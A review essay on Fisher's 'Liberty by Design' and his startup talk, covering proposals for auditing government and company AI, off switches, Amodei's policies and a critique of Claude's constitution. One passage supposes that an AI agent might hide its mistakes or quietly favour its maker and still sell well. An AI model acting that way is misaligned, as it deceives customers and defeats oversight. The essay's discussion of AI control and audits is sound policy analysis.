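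His ideas for de-escalation are thin. One is for rival countries to negotiate with the help of AIs trained on values they have agreed on. Another is to cover the moon with solar panels and share the energy, even with would-be dictators, so that they gain more by cooperating. Fisher says the moon receives 10,000 times as much power as any nation on Earth could ever generate. But by his figures, the United States would generate nearly 300,000 gigawatts if it covered itself in panels, as he imagines North Korea doing. The moon receives 10 million gigawatts of sunlight, which is only about 35 times as much, before any losses in the panels.

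There is some precedent for reforming institutions during a race. During the Cold War, Congress created the inspectors general and, in the same year, required intelligence agencies to get warrants from a special court for some surveillance inside the country. But those laws came three decades into the rivalry and after years of scandal, and Fisher doesn't expect to have that long. He also doubts that anyone would dare to insist on safeguards once a war had started.

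Some of Fisher's proposals are easier to reconcile with the AI race than others. Recording what the government's AI does and letting Congress read the records would hardly slow the race. Giving Congress equal computing power is harder to reconcile, because Fisher believes that scale will decide conflicts between automated states, and Congress would need another chip for every chip the executive used. A smaller guaranteed share might be more likely to survive a crisis. Approving each model would also cause delays, unless AI auditors were as fast as he hopes.

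Fisher proposes doing both at once, although in the sixth chapter he says Congress and the courts should get their AI first. That order seems better, partly because it gives Congress something to bargain with. A president who still needs money to automate the army has much more reason to accept inspectors in return than one whose army is already automated.

### Who may change the rules

Congress could pass most of this as ordinary law, if the president signed it or two-thirds of each chamber overrode a veto. But Fisher also wants it to be unconstitutional to build human-level AI that doesn't respect the Constitution. That would take an amendment, which two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states would have to support. States can ratify an amendment quickly, as in 1971, when they took only 100 days to approve a voting age of 18, but few politicians opposed that change. An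 AI amendment seems unlikely to pass that quickly while the parties disagree about whether to regulate AI at all.

When Trump issued an executive order on advanced models in June 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs said that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026). Three months later, the White House settled the next set of rules directly with six companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control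 standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### What restrains the government's own AI

These duties all fall on companies, as do those in the main state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The state laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they don't limit what a president may do with AI. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which preserves one of Fisher's implicit guardrails as long as the companies still have human employees.

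The government itself is using more AI. On the day of the accord, Trump also launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that agencies have begun using AI to write regulations, and that critics worry agencies' decisions will become harder to explain. An old check may still work, because American courts can strike down a regulation if the agency cannot give good reasons for it.

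Congress has far less access than Fisher wants. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that in October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. They wanted to know about record-keeping, supplier contracts and security. The president may have to preserve his chatbot conversations as presidential records, according to Dille (2026), in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*. But the public generally cannot request such records until at least five years after a president leaves office. Under Fisher's plan, Congress's AI would read the conversations as they happened.

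Some rules bind governments directly. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test their "high-impact" AI and keep it under human oversight, although agencies can waive these requirements. The European Union's AI Act bans public authorities from scoring citizens on their social behaviour and restricts police use of live facial recognition. Both exempt national security, which covers much of what Fisher fears most.

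### Amodei's proposals and Claude's constitution

The proposals closest to Fisher's come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes making autonomous weapons subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers, and suggests that judges or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch". He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop the government from buying personal data in bulk and analysing it for surveillance. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

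That right is much cheaper than Fisher's birthright, but it does nothing for people who don't know that the government is watching them. An off switch acts more directly than cutting off payments, but it would have to be very secure, because an enemy who could forge a court order could disarm the country.

Amodei goes further than Fisher in letting the government block dangerous models. Fisher worries that direct control over AI would help the government consolidate its power. Amodei tries to limit this danger by confining the blocking power to four risks, such as biological weapons, and by asking for protection against political favouritism. He also wants checks on companies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

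In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), a political economist who has worked on oversight at Meta finds such arrangements inadequate. The essay mainly criticizes Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it at any time. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose enlightened values did not bind his successors. As a first step, it proposes an outside board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay a model's release by 90 days, and employees could also petition for a delay.

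Fisher's plan answers part of this criticism, because he wants AI to follow the US Constitution as the courts interpret it, and no company can rewrite that. The company would still train the model and have to decide how it behaves where courts have not yet ruled. Congress's auditors could question those decisions if the government was buying the model. Fisher's audit proposal doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use, so those would still need something like the outside board.

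## His questions for startup founders and the public response

In a June 2025 talk at AI Startup School, Fisher described his worries about automated institutions to people who might soon found them. Y Combinator held the two-day event in a warehouse on a San Francisco pier. Kumar (2026), a Brown University student, writes in *Providence To San Francisco* that Y Combinator invited 2,500 students and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also spoke.

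Y Combinator released the recording, also titled *Ask These Questions Before Starting An AI Startup*, on 7 October 2025. Fisher opens by telling the audience that he is "extremely confused", probably more than ever before in his life. Summify's machine-made summary, which has the same title, is the fullest written account of the rest of the talk. It gives Fisher's reasoning mostly in words that aren't his. Fisher says his ability to predict where technology was going used to help his career, but now he mostly has questions. He leaves many of them open.

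### Whether to start a company

Fisher tells founders to plan for AI's capabilities two years ahead, instead of the often recommended six months, because he thinks AGI is extremely likely within the next few years. Summify gives his range as two to three years, which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He admits the date is uncertain but thinks every founder should consider how AGI would change their hiring, product and sales.

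On that timeline, some companies may not be worth starting. Fisher doubts that founders can still build revenue quickly and then sell the company. His doubt is reasonable, because a buyer pays for future income. Suppose a startup makes $5 million a year in profit. A buyer who expects ten more years of it might pay up to $50 million, ignoring interest, but one who expects AGI to end the business in two years would pay at most $10 million. To get a high price, a founder who shares Fisher's timeline would need to find a buyer who doesn't expect AGI so soon.

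Other speakers have been much more optimistic. An attendee from the law firm Fredrikson reports that at the 2026 event Altman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Y Combinator's Garry Tan all said there had never been a better time to start a company. They argued that AI weakens the advantages of established companies and that a founder with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can do more than ever. In *Garry Tan*, an interview with Warner, Tan says that companies with 10 or 20 people now routinely reach $10 million to $20 million in yearly revenue within 10 to 20 months. That is fast enough to build a sizeable business before Fisher's earliest date for AGI, though such growth is little evidence of how long the revenue will last.

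Fisher is less sure that AI favours newcomers. Startups have had some protection because large companies move slowly, but he expects these companies to use agents to choose and adopt new tools faster. Large companies also already have customers, so adding AI to an old product may work better than building a new one. And if a founder can build a product in a month, another founder can use the same tools to copy it. Fisher imagines a future model that could reproduce a whole startup from a prompt. Altman, Huang and Tan all stand to gain when more people start AI companies, but they could still be right about the next year or two.

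### When software becomes cheap to make

Fisher asks whether businesses will stop buying software and have AI write their own. He also considers nearly the opposite outcome, in which AI raises the standard for an exceptional application and customers keep paying for the best ones.

If AI makes software cheap to build, vendors might have to slash their prices well before most customers choose to build their own. Suppose a program costs $1 million a year to build and maintain, and 100 customers each pay $50,000 a year for it. If AI cut the cost by 90%, a customer could make its own version for $100,000 a year, which is still twice the vendor's price. If AI cut the cost by 99%, that version would cost $10,000. But the vendor would then be spending only $100 per customer, so it could charge $5,000 and keep its customers, though its revenue would fall by 90%.

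Some companies are already replacing software from outside vendors. A talk published by IT Revolution, which runs conferences on business technology, describes how two engineers replaced an outside survey platform that supported 30–40% of their company's revenue. The work took 90 days and saved $500,000 in vendor costs. In another IT Revolution talk, a software company called Skypoint explains how it replaced older vendors with applications built on Claude. Both are companies' accounts of their own successes, so they show that the switch is possible but not how common it is or how often it fails. The survey platform had become a problem partly because it was 18 years old and nobody was responsible for it. Its replacement could develop the same problem if the two engineers leave and nobody, human or AI, takes over the maintenance.

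Fisher also imagines software that AI writes when a user asks for it. Letting AI rearrange a screen seems fairly harmless, but letting it change a company's database could destroy records, and he did not think AI was trustworthy enough for that. He said that, at the time of the talk, an AI could work for about five minutes before its user had to review the result. In *Liberty by Design*, he says AI often finishes half-hour tasks ten times faster than a person, which is roughly consistent with that limit.

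He expects the market to improve on this, because companies will want agents that can run for days. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in any five minutes. A user who checks its work every five minutes can tolerate that, but an agent left alone for an eight-hour day would avoid serious mistakes only about 38% of the time. To raise that to 99%, its maker would have to cut the error rate about a hundredfold. Reliability is therefore worth a lot of money, and Fisher is probably right that some of that money will pay for alignment research. But customers pay to get rid of failures they notice, so an agent that hid its mistakes or quietly favoured its maker might still sell very well.

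### Which advantages last

Fisher advises founders to look for problems that will stay hard after AGI, such as energy, infrastructure, manufacturing and chips. He used to see a company's own data as a major advantage, but general-purpose models now often do better than anything a startup could train on its own data. He thinks the exceptions may be industries that guard their practical knowledge closely. For example, too little of what TSMC and ASML know about making chips is on the internet for a language model to learn it there.

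This argument is odd because he also wrote that AI learns unwritten skills through practice. If he is right, keeping the knowledge off the internet won't protect a company forever. He also names advanced robotics as a possible refuge, although in the book he expected AI to master robotics within a few years.

A better reason to expect these industries to last is that practice in them is slow and expensive. A batch of advanced chips spends about three months in a factory that can cost $20 billion, and simulations can replace only some of that practice. Working factories, permits and connections to the power grid would also stay scarce after everyone had the know-how. But the advice is hard for a student to follow, because the lasting advantage goes largely to whoever can pay for the factory.

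Skypoint is more hopeful about data. It used to regard code as its main defence against competitors, but now relies on its private data, its knowledge of the business and software that enforces regulations. A startup could acquire these without building a factory, though it is too early to know whether these defences will last.

### What has happened to programmers

Much of the talk supposes that companies will need far fewer people. The boldest forecasts about programming come from Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. According to Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, Cherny said in February that the job title "software engineer" could disappear by the end of the year. He also told Platformer that 100 times as many people would be writing code or using agents to write it. The two predictions are compatible, since he expects the work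 to spread to people with other titles. He set no deadline for the second, but the first looks wrong on timing, because companies still employ plenty of software engineers in early December.

Payroll data give a less dramatic picture. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since its peak in late 2022, while older developers had done much better. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain some of the fall, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI were taking over the simpler tasks companies used to give beginners.

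The total number of programmers matters less to Fisher's argument than how many work together. Even if Cherny is right about the hundredfold increase, those programmers might be spread across a huge number of tiny companies, each with few people who could object to what it was doing.

### Trusting a company with few employees

Fisher applies his argument about implicit guardrails to the startups his audience might build. A startup's AI agent may need access to a customer's private records and internal systems, so the customer has to trust both the agent and the company that controls it. In a highly automated company, a single person could change what the agent does without any colleague knowing. Big customers already worry that a small company can do the wrong thing quickly, and Fisher thinks automation could make them more reluctant to buy from startups.

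The amount of protection lost depends on what the employees would have done. A refusal often fails because someone else carries out the order, but a single person can be enough to expose it. Two junior employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, reported the blood-testing startup Theranos to regulators. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, reached the public directly, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

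As with refusals, somebody is less likely to speak up when fewer people know, and few may know even at a company with many employees. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had about 300 employees when it collapsed in 2022, but only a few of Sam Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues knew that its code let his trading firm take customers' money. AI could shrink that group even at companies that keep hiring, because the founder would no longer need a programmer to write such code. Early employees of a startup also tend to own a larger share of it, which gives them more to lose by speaking up.

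Fisher suggests that companies could agree to binding, continuous audits, perhaps by a neutral AI. The audits would need to be binding because a founder could cancel a voluntary one once customers depended on the product. They would need to be continuous because a company can change an agent's behaviour overnight, long before an annual inspection.

This seems more practical than his plan for auditing the government, because a startup has something to gain from it. Many software companies already pay accountants to examine their security, since large customers insist on seeing the report. A startup that accepted Fisher's audits might win contracts that its rivals could not. But an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for customers to choose the auditor and share the cost. Even then, an AI could inspect only what passed through the company's systems.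 It would miss two founders making a plan over dinner, although it might catch them when they carried it out.

Fisher also asks founders to consider what society needs, as well as following Y Combinator's advice to make something people want. He thinks Silicon Valley has moved from wanting to change the world to asking how to make money from AI, and that this may be the last chance to build companies whose products are good for people's long-term mental health as well as enjoyable to use. He argues that such companies can also find customers. That is plausible for audits, which buyers have their own reasons to want, but less so for an app that makes more money the longer people stay on it. For such apps, Fisher is relying on founders to accept lower profits.

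### How people received the book and the talk

*Liberty by Design* seems to have attracted very little public discussion. Searches for it on Hacker News, LessWrong and Reddit turn up no reviews or debates, and no replies from Fisher to critics. Y Combinator's recording of the talk had about 47,300 views by 26 June 2026, but published reactions to it are just as hard to find, and the view count doesn't show whether viewers agreed with him.

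The silence isn't evidence that Fisher is wrong. It does mean that his proposals have had little of the public criticism he asked for.
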